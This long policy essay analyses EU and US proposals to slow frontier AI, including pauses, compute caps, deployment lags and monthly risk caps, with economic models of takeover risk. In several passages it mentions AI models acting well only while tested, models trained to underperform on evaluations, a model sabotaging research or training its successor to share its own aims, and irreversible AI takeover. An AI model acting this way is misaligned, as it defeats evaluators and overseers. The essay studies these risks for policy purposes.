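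The Commission set aside hypothetical incidents before looking more closely at the rest. This is sensible for deciding whether to regulate tenant screening, where harm happens often enough to leave a record. But an AI catastrophe has never happened, so a review limited to actual harm leaves it out. The Commission can add a use to the high-risk list only if the use falls within one of the list's eight existing areas and is at least as risky as the uses already on it. AI that designs pathogens does not clearly fit any of the eight areas.

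The review also does not measure how well the Act prevents ordinary harm. The high-risk duties did not yet apply, and the bans had applied for little more than a year, without enforcement. Most governments that responded thought it was too early to change the lists.

### A model that favours prohibition

Herzog (2024) attaches probabilities to AI risk in *Is artificial intelligence a hazardous technology?*, in the *European Journal of Futures Research*. The paper consists of an economic theory and a simulation. Herzog recommends prohibiting applications that carry existential risk and regulating the rest lightly or not at all.

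In the basic theory, a regulator chooses L, the intensity of AI use. More AI brings benefits U, which grow more slowly as L rises, and risks P, which grow faster. Welfare W is highest where the two balance at the margin:

W_U · U′(L) + W_P · P′(L) = 0

Here W_U is the welfare gained from a little more benefit, and W_P, which is negative, is the change in welfare from a little more risk. This is an ordinary trade-off, so some middle level of AI use is best.

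Herzog then lets risk accumulate over time:

dP/dt = αL − βA − γP

AI use adds to risk at rate α. Protection, A, reduces risk at rate β, which represents how well regulation works, and some of the risk fades by itself at rate γ. In this version of the model, the best level of protection is either zero or the maximum. Herzog concludes that a government facing existential risk should either prohibit the technology or leave it alone.

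That conclusion depends heavily on the equation's assumption that every unit of protection costs the same and removes the same amount of risk. Under that assumption, if the first unit is worth buying, the last one is too. If later safeguards achieved less than earlier ones, as seems likely, a middle level of protection could be best. The model also represents all AI use as a single quantity, with no separate category for dangerous applications, and the derivation assumes that AI use stays above zero. It therefore cannot show that banning some applications and permitting others is the best policy.

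The simulation starts from US total factor productivity, the part of economic output that growth in labour and capital does not explain. The series runs from 1950 to 2034, so its last years are projections. Herzog fits a curve to it and uses a Bayesian model to derive low, middle and high growth rates of 1.0, 2.0 and 2.8 percent. The simulation then uses an assumed relationship between productivity, AI intensity and risk to convert these rates into probabilities of harm by 2100 of 0.002, 0.004 and 0.006 percent.

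Herzog values each life at $9 million, or $72 quadrillion for 8 billion people. Multiplying this by the probabilities gives an expected cost of $1.44 to $4.32 trillion. Herzog says these probabilities are for "normal" risks and that the risk of extinction could be significantly higher, without giving a figure. Yet the calculation treats a normal event as killing everyone on Earth.

American productivity figures cannot support a claim about catastrophe because they contain no AI disasters or near misses, and most of them date from before AI had much economic importance. The tiny probabilities come from the assumed relationship and would change with it. Herzog also never estimates β, so the paper cannot compare the risk with and without regulation.

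Herzog sees the results as support for the EU's approach to extremely high-risk applications. But the AI Act's high-risk tier consists mostly of uses such as hiring and credit software, which the Act permits, and its bans cover abuses such as social scoring, so neither is a list of existential risks.

### Whether weak rules lead to strict ones

The Act might also reduce catastrophic risk indirectly, by making stricter rules more likely later. Michael Dickens, who wants an international ban on superintelligent AI until it can be proven safe, cautiously argues on these grounds for weak rules such as compulsory safety testing, incident reporting and whistleblower protection. He thinks such rules have little direct effect on extinction risk. A compulsory test might catch a catastrophic flaw, but a model may detect the test and behave well only while it lasts.

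He sees more value in what governments learn. If companies have to publish test results and employees can safely speak out, an alarming incident is more likely to become public while there is still time to halt development. Governments that want to restrict training will also need to know who can train advanced models. The EU's rules for general-purpose models help with this by requiring developers to notify the Commission and report incidents.

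Dickens is unsure whether weak rules make politicians more willing to pass strong ones. Weak rules might instead cause regulation fatigue, where politicians feel they have dealt with AI and do not want to return to it. A campaigner who spends a year on a disclosure law also loses the chance to spend it on a stricter one. Dickens thinks the stricter law is probably the better use of time, especially if superintelligent AI is close. But he points out that publicly supporting a weak bill has almost no downside if no stronger bill is competing with it.

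The evidence he found is inconclusive. Some weak laws were followed by strong ones and others were not, and even where a strong law followed, growing public concern may have caused both. The most rigorous work he found was a 1983 meta-analysis by Beaman and colleagues of the foot-in-the-door effect, the idea that people who agree to a small request become more likely to agree to a large one. The results were mixed, and some studies found the opposite. The studies also tested how individuals respond to requests, so their results may not apply well to legislatures passing laws under pressure from voters and companies.

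Even a small indirect effect could outweigh the direct effect of the high-risk tier, so it matters a great deal whether that effect raises or lowers risk. In an example with invented numbers, the Act makes a strict international rule 5 percentage points more likely, and that rule would cut the risk of catastrophe by 20 points. The Act would then reduce the risk by one point, ten times the reduction in the earlier example. If regulation fatigue instead made the strict rule 5 points less likely, the Act would raise the risk by one point.

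The Act's history so far gives some support to both sides. The Commission's review in May 2026 identified AI-generated intimate images as a gap in the law, and by July the EU had amended the Act to ban the systems that make them, so a stricter rule can follow documented harm. But those images had many identifiable victims, and the same amendment postponed the high-risk duties by a year or more.

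## Limits on frontier AI research in the United States

The EU's AI Act mostly leaves companies free to develop what they like until they sell it. In the United States, some of the people developing AI have asked for a way to slow that development. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI development. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* lists OpenAI's chief scientist and chief research officer as signatories, and Anthropic says its chief executive and several co-founders also signed.

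The think tank IFP breaks the letter into three claims: companies are close to fully automating AI research, automation would pose serious risks, and having the option to pace it is a good response. IFP found empirical support for the first claim and mostly qualitative arguments for the other two. It also called "pacing" vague because the word could cover many policies.

About a week after the letter, the AI Futures Project published its four options for pacing AI within the United States. The group had spent most of a week on them and considered none polished. It suggested that the government adopt them roughly in order, from easiest to hardest, but choose only one of the second and third.

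The options target the takeoff, which the group defines as the period from Automated Coder to Top-Expert-Dominating AI. Automated Coder is AI so good that a company would rather fire all its software engineers than give it up. Top-Expert-Dominating AI outperforms the best human experts at virtually every cognitive task. In the summer, the group's median forecasts for Automated Coder ranged from 2027 to 2030. By November its members expected faster progress. According to *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), all of them now think an AI that can replace a company's whole human research staff will probably arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development.

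### A temporary pause

The simplest option is a pause, which the government could enforce by requiring companies to use all their compute for inference (running finished models to answer requests) for outside customers. Compute that customers did not need would sit idle, and nobody could train a new frontier model. The group thinks a pause could begin with almost no preparation because it is simple to enforce.

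Some progress would continue during a pause. Companies could generate training data for use after the pause, and their engineers could still find cheaper ways to run existing models. The delay depends mainly on how long the pause lasts. The group estimates that China would take about a year to catch up if American companies stopped, so a government that wants to keep its lead could pause for roughly a year at most.

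The group first presented the pause as a stopgap and has since come to support it more strongly. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, calls for pausing AI research and development as soon as possible and using the time to negotiate with China. He was replying to Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), who calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, arguing that authoritarian states might build advanced AI first and that the world would lose great benefits. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, objects that a country that halts AI progress may have to resume it later from a worse position.

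### Minimum shares of compute

The second option reserves at least 70 percent of compute for customers and at least 25 percent for safety research, which leaves up to 5 percent for continued development.

The safety research would have to be public, because a regulator cannot easily tell it apart from capability research. Many projects combine the two, and the company knows far more about them than an inspector does. If a company used its safety allowance to improve its models, it would pay for all the computing and have to share the results with its competitors. Auditors would only need to check that the company had published the work.

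A drawback of publication is that a company may keep its best code out of safety experiments for fear of leaking it, making the experiments less informative about its real systems. The group would therefore start at about 5 percent and allow exceptions, for example for code that reveals a model's architecture. It would raise the share to 25 percent once the arrangement was producing safety progress without too much capability progress.

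The group's modelling assumes that safety research would still advance capabilities as much as another 5 percent of compute would, bringing the total to 10 percent. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) describes an illustrative company that spends 64 percent of its compute on capability research and 19 percent on customers. The rule would cut the compute behind new capabilities at such a company from 64 percent to the equivalent of 10 percent, a reduction of about five sixths.

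Larsen and Dean, who work with the AI Futures Project, turned this option into a single cap on capability research. They roughly estimate that a 15 percent cap starting in January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion, in which AI research accelerates itself, by a year. They think a year is most likely too short to prevent an AI takeover, so they want governments to use it to prepare a more durable policy.

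A fixed share also provides most of its extra time early in the takeoff, when models are still fairly weak. The group would prefer to have that time later, when each advance is more dangerous and AI systems can help more with safety research.

### A waiting period for new models

The third option, the nine-month lag on models used for AI research, would temporarily keep the most capable model out of that work. That model would be best able to sabotage research or train its successor to share its aims. The public would also often get a new model before the company's own researchers could use it in their work, which would give society more time to respond.

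The rule has little effect if AI improves slowly, because a nine-month-old model is then almost as good as a new one. During a rapid takeoff, the old model would be far behind. People who doubt a rapid takeoff will happen would therefore lose little by accepting the rule.

Amodei has proposed a shorter wait of 60 to 90 days, which a government agency could extend, and Anthropic is trying out a 14-day wait. Lifland modelled both waits. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) presents separate calculations using the takeoff model from Lifland's group.

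| Length of wait | AI that replaces human AI researchers (Lifland) | AI that automates nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | Superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks later | about 4 weeks later | 37 days later |
| 60 to 90 days | about 2 months later | 3.5 to 5 months later | 126 days later (60-day wait) |

These delays are short because researchers would keep using the best model that had already completed its waiting period, which would be only slightly behind the newest one. Lifland's figures are medians of wide distributions. For the longer wait, he generously assumed that the rule would start in January 2027 and apply to every small improvement in a model.

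In Lifland's results, the last milestone is delayed by 1.7 to 2 times the length of the wait. At the same ratio, a nine-month wait would delay it by 15 to 18 months. This is only my extrapolation, and the lower end seems more likely because the ratio is smaller for the longer waits.

One reader who commented on the AI Futures Project's post worried that capabilities would build up during the wait without feedback from real use. The reader also pointed out that it is hard to say when a model's training ends, since companies keep adjusting models after the main run. A company could also argue that a slightly modified old model is still old.

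elifland and romeo (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, judge compute caps to be about as good as waiting periods or slightly better. Leaving politics aside, they would combine the two, because a cap slows research at once and a wait has more effect later. A California bill introduced in December 2026 would do this. According to Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing SB 27*, it would impose both a compute cap and a waiting period from April 2027 on developers that spend more than $1 billion a year on frontier research and have trained at least one very large model.

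### A cap on monthly risk

The first three options limit the speed of research, which is only a rough guide to its danger, while the fourth limits the danger directly. Outside assessors would work at each company with the same access as employees and estimate the existential risk from its activities over a coming period. The government would take a weighted average of their estimates, using the same weights for every company, and require the average to stay below a ceiling.

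A company could then choose the cheapest way to comply. It might use algorithms that need ten times the compute but are easier to control, or pay for closer monitoring of the AI systems it uses internally. If its staff caught a model trying to train its successor to serve the model's own aims, the company could withdraw the model until it had a fix. If it could show that a new model was safe, it could go ahead without delay.

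The group originally called this its best guess at the ideal system, but thought it would need the most preparation. Assessors would have to produce numerical estimates, which nobody yet knows how to do well. The evaluation organisation METR already has wide access to some companies, but the risk report the group cites contains no such estimates.

Even defining an AI takeover is difficult. It would probably happen in many steps, so assessors would need to decide which step counts. If they waited until a billion people were dead, no government could act on the finding. But companies and governments may not agree that an earlier sign, such as a chief executive losing the ability to switch off the company's own data centre, is a takeover.

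### From 75 to 40 percent

The group illustrated the risk cap with a takeoff that would last 18 months at full speed and carry a 75 percent chance of irreversible AI takeover. It suggested that the cap could lower that chance to around 40 percent while the United States stayed ahead of China. As calculated earlier, this reduction of 35 percentage points, or 47 percent of the risk, requires a 63 percent cut in cumulative hazard. The group gave these numbers "for the sake of example" and said it was highly uncertain about both the speed of takeoff and the difficulty of making AI safe. The figures therefore reflect the group's judgment of what a good rule might achieve, rather than the results of a model or survey.

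The group added that, with three frontier companies, 40 percent would mean an average risk of roughly 1 percent a month. It did not set out the calculation, but the hazard formula gives about the same answer. A 40 percent risk is a cumulative hazard of 0.51, and dividing that by 3 companies and 18 months gives

0.51 / (3 × 18) = 0.0095

or just under 1 percent per company per month. Without the cap, the same division gives about 2.5 percent.

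Capping each of three companies at a 1 percent risk per month keeps the total risk near 40 percent only if the takeoff still lasts about 18 months, but the cap is meant to make it last longer. If the takeoff stretched to 30 months, the total risk would be 59 percent, the same as for five companies over 18 months. To hold the total at 40 percent for three companies over 30 months, a government would have to lower the monthly cap to a little under 0.6 percent. The government would therefore need to tighten the cap if the takeoff lasted longer or more companies joined.

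The 1 percent is also an average. The group expects risk to rise during the takeoff, so the highest monthly ceiling would be above 1 percent. Even 1 percent is very high by the standards of other industries, and a failure here could destroy humanity's future. The US aviation regulator allows at most a one-in-a-billion chance of a catastrophic failure per flight hour. One percent a month is about 1 in 73,000 per hour, nearly 14,000 times as much.

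If takeoff begins in the next few years, a delay of a year or so wouldn't move any of the danger out of the near term, which ends in 2046. All 35 points of the reduction would therefore have to come from making the takeoff safer, mainly through what researchers and companies do with the extra time. The example assumes this step, which Gan (2026) tries to model in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*.

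At a starting risk of 10 percent instead of 75, a 63 percent cut in hazard would be worth only about 6 points.

### Whether companies could game the rules

A company under a compute rule could pay an outside firm to generate training data with the company's model, count this as serving a customer, and then buy the data back. It could also train new models on its records of customers' conversations. The group would forbid both. It thinks harsh penalties and protection for whistleblowers might be enough to enforce these bans, but would prefer auditors inside the companies as well.

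Larsen and Dean would have companies log every computing job, sort the jobs into capability research and other work, and publish the totals for an independent auditor to verify. They admit they cannot define capability research precisely. As a rule of thumb, they would count any work that improves capabilities, even if it also improves safety. This rule makes cheating harder but could discourage some useful safety research.

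If the government adjusts the limits based on how capable models are, companies may also train models to do badly on the tests. The group thinks auditors could detect this by training a model further on the tested tasks to see whether hidden ability appears, and by using AI to search the company's research records for signs that it trained the model to do badly.

All of this depends on auditors having access to the companies. A reader replying to the group's post noted that Anthropic gives METR access voluntarily, so a company could withdraw access as soon as an audit threatened to delay training. Another pointed out that bank examiners have a legal right of access and can arrive unannounced. The group wants the government to be able to compel audits, and says creating an agency with that power may require an act of Congress.

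### Pressure on the assessors

A risk estimate depends more on judgement than a count of compute shares does, and companies would have billions of dollars at stake in each estimate. In its original post, the group warned that companies would press assessors to call their models safe, and that a badly run system could crowd out rules that are harder to manipulate.

By November this worry had become a reason to reject the approach for now. In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, written for the AI Futures Project, Westover (2026) considers a policy closely related to the risk cap, under which a company must convince outside auditors that a model is safe before deploying it. Westover argues that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a convincing case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. In Westover's view, auditors would have to rely on intuition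 while under great pressure to approve models, and companies might continue as before, but with official approval.

Westover also thinks such a system may act too late. It would not restrain a company that has yet to build anything dangerous, even if thieves could steal its discoveries, and it leaves little time for international negotiations if the warning comes at the last minute. Westover would start with blunter rules, such as a six-month waiting period, a ban on using models made after January 2026 for AI research, or a cap on research compute. Meanwhile, researchers could develop better ways to assess risk.

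This weakens the 40 percent example, because it came with the risk cap and the group now prefers to begin with other rules. The result is also sensitive to assessors' errors. If every company complied but the true risk were always twice the assessors' estimate, the cumulative hazard under the cap would be 1.02 instead of 0.51, and the chance of takeover would be 64 percent. That would eliminate more than two thirds of the expected benefit.

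### Legal authority and time

The group believes the US government could require pacing today with little setup time. Another commenter on its post replied that no existing law mentions limits on compute or training. Two statutes seem the most likely candidates. The Supreme Court has already ruled that the first, an emergency economic powers act, does not authorize peacetime tariffs. The second, the Defense Production Act, is meant to increase factory production, so using it to restrict data centres would require a novel reading. The commenter expected a new law and the regulations under it to take four to six years.

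Other readers thought this too pessimistic, because Congress passed emergency laws within days or weeks of the 11 September 2001 attacks and the start of the Covid-19 pandemic, and the executive branch has already put pressure on AI companies without a specific law. Both points are fair, but Congress would probably pass an emergency law only after an emergency, and informal pressure is a weak basis for inspecting a company's computers every month.

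If the group is right about 2027, a delay of even two years could mean that the rules take effect after the takeoff. Suppose the risk cap applied only for the last 6 of the 18 months, and the hazard was the same every month. The chance of takeover would fall from 75 percent to about 67 percent, rather than to 40 percent. The delay would sacrifice less of the cap's benefit if most of the danger came at the end.

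### Progress in China

An American rule would not bind Chinese companies, and many opponents fear that it would let those companies win. Amodei opposes a pause largely for this reason. The group responds that the American lead in capabilities is 4 to 8 months, by its estimate, but that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped, because much Chinese progress comes from copying American models and algorithms. Slower American research would leave Chinese companies with less to copy.

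The United States could also speed up again if China were about to overtake it. American companies cannot yet protect their models from foreign spies, so if they raced to build superhuman AI, China might steal it almost immediately. The group therefore thinks that slowing down while improving security could even widen the American lead at the level where it matters most. That is possible, but security would have to improve quickly, and a rule on compute does not ensure that.

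In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, published by the research organisation Forethought, Parrack (2026) argues that the US lead over China should be judged by compute rather than months. The United States has about nine times as much AI compute as China. As AI takes over more of the research, extra compute can do the work of extra researchers, so the United States could catch up fast after a slowdown.

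By a rough calculation, if American companies could use only 15 percent of their compute for capability research, while Chinese companies used the 64 percent in Larsen and Dean's example, the United States would still devote about twice as much compute to this research as China. But if three American companies split that compute equally, each would have only about 70 percent of the Chinese total, and Parrack considers the possibility that China will pool its compute while the United States cannot. The American advantage would also shrink if export controls on chips failed.

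China's response is the hardest part to predict. It might adopt similar rules because its leaders are also worried about losing control of AI, and an American slowdown would make an offer to negotiate more credible. It might also treat the slowdown as an opportunity. The group estimates that domestic rules can gain about a year at most, and Lifland thinks it would take many years of slower progress to make the risk very small. The group therefore sees domestic pacing as a step towards an international agreement such as its Plan A.

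### Whether government control would make AI less safe

Some critics who accept that AI may be catastrophic still oppose regulation because they distrust governments more than companies. Politicians have little reason to care about harm after the next election or outside their borders, and strong reasons to want better weapons. Nuclear technology is the critics' main example. Governments regulated civilian nuclear power so heavily that it stagnated in many countries, while they built enough weapons to threaten civilisation. AI rules could likewise hold back useful products without restricting military systems, or give a government control of the most powerful technology in the world.

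Well-intended laws can also have bad results. American environmentalists won strong laws in the 1970s that opponents of wind and solar farms now use to delay clean energy.

Supporters of pacing reply that leaving companies unregulated would not keep armies away from AI, and that they want a few specific rules, not more government control in general. How easily a government could misuse a rule depends partly on its design. The AI Futures Project notes that a compute limit applies equally to every frontier company and that a breach is fairly easy to prove, so an administration could not easily use it against a company it disliked. A risk cap gives officials and assessors much more discretion. IFP similarly advises policymakers to avoid creating a regulator that someone is likely to misuse.

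The objection is weaker the more dangerous AI would be without the cap. If the starting risk is 75 percent and the cap cuts the hazard by 63 percent, the government would have to create a new 58 percent risk of catastrophe before the cap did more harm than good. If the starting risk is 10 percent, a new risk of just over 6 percent would cancel the benefit. Two people with the same low opinion of government could therefore reasonably disagree about the cap because they disagree about the starting risk.

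### The White House accord and Anthropic's delay

No federal law yet imposes any of the four options. Amodei's essay from earlier in the autumn, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for slower capability gains so that risk prevention could keep up. As a first step, he wanted companies to give independent evaluators access similar to that of employees. Anthropic has begun to do so, and Amodei writes that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence advocated similar steps across the industry. These evaluators could later help enforce a limit on research, but they do not themselves slow research or set aside compute for safety.

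Anthropic has also postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei says the main reasons are to better protect the model's weights from theft and to improve alignment, meaning that the model pursues the goals its developers intend (quoted in StanislavKrym, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, 2026). He says no incident prompted the decision. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) reports that the delay could grow if the company is not satisfied with its progress by January.

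Using a model, Lifland estimated that Anthropic's 14-day waiting period would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, and thinks this is a slight underestimate. The effect is so small because the rest of Anthropic's research continues. The waiting period would do more if the company kept it up throughout takeoff, but Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds it hopelessly inadequate. He compares it to slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour when driving near a cliff in thick fog.

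Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial", since American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He and Lifland can both be right, because Amodei is considering what Anthropic may lose to its competitors, while Lifland is estimating how much later the danger arrives. Neither figure includes the value of the security work, which could matter far more than a delay of 2 or 3 days if it prevents the theft of the next model. A rule that bound all American companies would spare a cautious company most of the loss to domestic rivals, and a pause on all frontier research would delay the danger much longer than starting one training run late.

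## Economic models of slower AI research

The AI Futures Project's estimated drop from 75 to 40 percent assumes that researchers will use extra time to make AI safer. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, put that assumption into equations in a group of papers from autumn 2026. The papers show what else someone who accepts both estimates must believe, and how much less slower research would help if those beliefs are wrong. They cannot confirm that the estimates are right.

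### How the model works

Gan models the takeoff as a rise in capability from 0 (Automated Coder) to 1 (Top-Expert-Dominating AI). At full speed, a company uses 50 percent of its compute for capability research, 5 percent for safety research and 45 percent for serving customers. Its total compute doubles every six months, and better models speed up research. The rise takes 18 months, but capability passes 0.5 only after about 15.

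The hazard per month at any moment is

(h + k × v) × e^(−S)

Here h is the state hazard per month at that level of capability, k is the step hazard per unit of capability gained, and v is the pace of progress, in capability gained per month.

S is safety knowledge, which grows as researchers learn. It reduces both kinds of hazard by the same proportion, and adding 0.69 to S halves all later hazard. In the main version, knowledge never goes out of date, so what researchers learn from a weak AI model protects people from much stronger ones.

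Slower research adds state hazard and leaves step hazard unchanged, so it can lower total hazard only by giving safety knowledge more time to grow before AI reaches each dangerous level.

Gan also assumes that state and step hazard each make up half of the total hazard at full speed, and that three quarters of the total comes in the second half of the climb, the last three months. Both assumptions favour early safety work, because when the takeoff begins, waiting is nearly safe and almost all of the danger is still to come.

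### How fast safety knowledge has to grow

Gan worked backwards from the AI Futures Project's figures to set the rate at which safety research reduces hazard. The group gave 40 percent as the risk under a monthly risk cap, but Gan treated it as the risk with a 12-month pause at the start of the takeoff, with safety research continuing at its usual 5 percent share and total compute staying constant. This substitution is a modelling choice that affects later results.

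A 75 percent risk is a cumulative hazard of 1.386, and a 40 percent risk is 0.511. If waiting cost nothing, 12 months of learning would have to cut later hazard to 0.511/1.386, or 37 percent of its original level, which is a cut of 8.0 percent a month. Waiting does cost a little, because the first model has a state hazard of 0.00235 a month. If safety knowledge grows by σ a month, the equation to solve is

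0.00235 × (1 − e^(−12σ))/σ + 1.386 × e^(−12σ) = 0.511

The first term is the hazard during the pause, which falls as researchers learn. The second is the hazard of the takeoff that follows. Solving gives σ = 0.0861, which makes the two terms 0.018 and 0.493. Each month of research cuts all later hazard by 1 − e^(−0.0861), or 8.3 percent, rather than 8.6 percent, because σ is a rate inside an exponent.

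At that rate, safety research halves the danger of every future model about every eight months, using 5 percent of the company's compute. That is a lot to expect when researchers cannot yet measure how much their work reduces risk. With the starting risk still at 75 percent, the same formula gives a risk of 57 percent after the pause if knowledge grows half as fast, and 67 percent if it grows a quarter as fast.

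The 40 percent is an input to this calculation, so nothing in the model is independent evidence for it.

### Slower research when nobody learns

If σ is zero, the pause adds 12 × 0.00235 = 0.028 to the cumulative hazard and removes nothing, so the risk rises from 75 to 75.7 percent. The increase is small only because the pause comes at the start, when the model is weak. Just before the end of the takeoff, the state hazard would be about 0.6 a month, and a one-month pause would raise the risk to 86 percent.

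A lasting slowdown does more harm than an early pause. Gan simulates a version of the AI Futures Project's minimum shares in which safety research gets 25 percent of compute and capability research only 7.7 percent. This lengthens the takeoff from 18 to 30 months and, without learning, raises the risk from 75 to 80.4 percent. Step hazard stays at 0.69, while state hazard grows from 0.69 to 0.93. State hazard grows proportionally less than the length of the takeoff because most of the extra time falls at the early, safer levels.

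Gan proves that if researchers learn nothing and some state hazard exists, any constant limit on the share of compute for capability research raises the risk. The same is true if they learn very slowly. When they learn at a hundredth of the fitted rate, the minimum shares still raise the risk, to 79.6 percent, but at a quarter of the fitted rate the shares lower it by 15 points.

A lag on the models used for research does worse when nobody learns, because most of the time it adds comes late in the takeoff. It raises the risk by almost 17 percentage points, to about 92 percent.

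### Compute that builds up during a pause

The calculation of σ assumed that compute did not grow during the pause. In practice, companies would probably keep installing chips they had already ordered, and at Gan's rate of growth, a company would end a 12-month pause with four times as much compute. Gan assumes that quadrupling compute doubles the speed of research. Because research would be faster after the pause, a year's pause at the start of the takeoff would delay its end by only about five months.

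This lowers the risk even if nobody learns anything. The company passes through the later, more dangerous levels faster than it would have without the pause, so it accumulates less state hazard there. Waiting still adds 0.028 to the cumulative hazard, but the faster progress removes 0.201, so the risk falls from 75 to 70.3 percent.

The benefit disappears if the pause begins in month 12.8, because the company then holds a more dangerous model while it waits. A pause that begins in month 15 raises the risk by 7.7 points.

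This result is strange because people who worry about pauses usually count built-up compute among the dangers. The AI Futures Project, for example, warns that compute left unused under an international agreement could cause a very fast takeoff once the agreement ends. Gan reaches the opposite conclusion by assuming that a step is no more dangerous when a company takes it quickly. If rushing makes each step riskier, because staff have less time to notice problems, the build-up could turn a helpful pause into a harmful one, so the five points are too fragile to count in favour of a pause.

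A government could also keep the limits in place after the pause. With four times the compute, a company needs only an eighth of it, instead of half, to repeat the original rise in capability exactly a year late. Gan simulates a one-year pause at the start of the takeoff, during which the company moves its capability compute into safety research. Capability then rises at the original pace. With learning back at the fitted rate, the risk falls to 15 percent, compared with 20 percent when the company returns to its full research share after a similar pause.

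### Safety research that customers pay for

Extra safety research does not have to slow capabilities at all, because the compute can come from customers. In a companion paper on safety compute, Gan works out how much this could achieve under three policy settings:

- Customers may lose at most 11.5 percent of the value of the services they would have received during the takeoff, or about two months' worth.
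- No level of capability may arrive more than 12 months late.
- Capability research keeps its 50 percent of compute.

If the company raises the safety share of compute from 5 to 14.8 percent and keeps it there, the risk falls from 75 to 57.7 percent. The risk falls further, to 51 percent, if the company does the work early, giving more than a third of compute to safety at the beginning and returning to 5 percent by the middle of the climb. Knowledge gained early protects people from more of the danger ahead. Customers also lose less when compute goes to safety early, because the company has less of it then and its models are weaker.

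The same policy lowers a starting risk of 25 percent to 14 percent, and a starting risk of 10 percent to about 5 percent. It cuts the cumulative hazard by just under half in each case, so the reduction shrinks from 24 percentage points to 11 and then to 5 only because there is less risk to remove.

This is probably the most useful result in the papers for a government that fears losing its lead, because every new capability still arrives on its original date. Letting the company also cut capability research lowers the risk by less than one more point at this budget. The gain is larger if customers have to give up more.

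The estimate still depends on the fitted learning rate, which assumes that a year's pause would leave a 40 percent risk. Under that assumption, early safety work leaves a 51 percent risk. That figure rises to 58 percent if the pause would leave a 50 percent risk, and falls to 43 percent if it would leave 30 percent. The risk is also much lower if the takeoff is slow, because researchers have longer to learn. With a 36-month takeoff, it is 25 percent.

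### Ten versions of the model

Gan compares six rules under ten sets of assumptions about safety research. One is the main version, and three others assume that safety research is a quarter, half or one and a half times as productive as in that version. In four others, its productivity triples as models improve, half of what researchers learn stops applying to stronger models, safety research benefits from growing compute, or a fifth of safety compute also advances capability. In the last two, some danger continues after the takeoff.

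The starting risk is 75 percent in every version. Gan adjusts each rule so that it delays each level of capability by at most 12 months, except for the minimum safety share that customers pay for, which causes no delay. The table shows how many percentage points each rule takes off the risk. A minus sign means the risk rises.

| Rule | Main version | Safety research a quarter as productive | Half of knowledge stops applying | Range over all ten |
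|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum shares for customers and safety | 58.6 | 15.3 | 47.2 | 15.3 to 70.9 |
| Pause, with freed compute going to safety | 54.8 | 20.8 | 41.9 | 20.8 to 67.8 |
| Minimum safety share, paid for by customers | 29.1 | 7.4 | 21.3 | 7.4 to 43.7 |
| Pause, with all compute going to customers | 12.3 | 6.4 | 9.5 | 6.4 to 16.7 |
| Monthly risk cap | 10.5 | −24.5 | −1.9 | −24.5 to 73.7 |
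| Lag on models used for research | 6.8 | −12.1 | −0.1 | −12.1 to 36.0 |

The reduction of 15 to 71 points comes from setting minimum shares of compute for both customers and safety research, which also leaves less for capability research. A minimum for safety research alone achieves about half that reduction or slightly more. In the main version, a pause does more than 40 points better if the freed compute goes to safety research than if it all goes to customers. The pause that the AI Futures Project first described is the weaker kind, in which all compute serves customers.

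Every rule does worst when safety research is a quarter as productive. In that case, the two rules that combine early safety work with slower capability research still reduce risk, but the risk cap and the lag increase it. Both take effect late. A company at full speed would not reach Gan's cap until month 13, and would then have to move slowly through the most dangerous levels. This makes each month safer but adds many more months at those levels. The cap also raises the risk by 24 points if a fifth of safety compute advances capability.

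The 40 percent figure began as the AI Futures Project's guess about a risk cap. In Gan's main version, the cap leaves a 64.5 percent risk, and Gan reaches 40 percent only by treating the cap as an early pause. The simulated company slows down only when it hits the cap, but a real company that knew the cap was coming might start its safety work earlier. Still, a government that wants the 40 percent should probably require the early safety work directly.

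### Whether a risk cap and a deadline can both hold

A government might want to promise that the monthly risk will stay under a cap and that no capability will arrive more than a year late. Gan calculates how productive safety research has to be for the government to be able to keep both promises.

The cap is a hazard of 0.0492 a month for three companies together, or about 1.6 percent each. Without any safety knowledge, the final model would have a state hazard of 2.82 a month, 57 times the cap. To meet the cap, safety knowledge has to reach ln 57, or 4.05. If a company put all its compute into safety research, knowledge would grow by 0.236 a month and reach 4.05 in 17.2 months. The original takeoff plus a year's delay is 30 months. So if safety research produces knowledge at less than 57 percent (17.2/30) of Gan's fitted rate, no policy can meet the cap while limiting the delay to a year.

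A policy that does keep them starts by devoting all compute to safety research for a year. The company then makes the original climb with an eighth of its compute and uses the rest for safety research. This works if safety research is at least 69 percent as productive as the fitted rate. The remaining risk is 8 percent at that level and 2 percent at the fitted rate. But customers would get no AI services for two and a half years, which no company or government is likely to accept.

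If the government could be sure of the fitted rate, a milder version would be enough. The company would study safety for seven and a half months, and customers would keep 39 percent of compute during the climb. Customers would lose about half the value of two years' services, or 4 percent of the value over five years, and the risk would be 8 percent.

### Companies that race each other

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, applies the model to three competing companies. Each gains by finishing first but bears only part of the danger its speed creates. They race through the takeoff in 18 months, with the usual 75 percent risk. A shared limit on research, set at the level best for the three companies together, would lengthen the takeoff to 69 months and reduce the risk to 4.1 percent. If the companies kept racing but had to devote 25 percent of compute to safety,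 the risk would be 53.6 percent.

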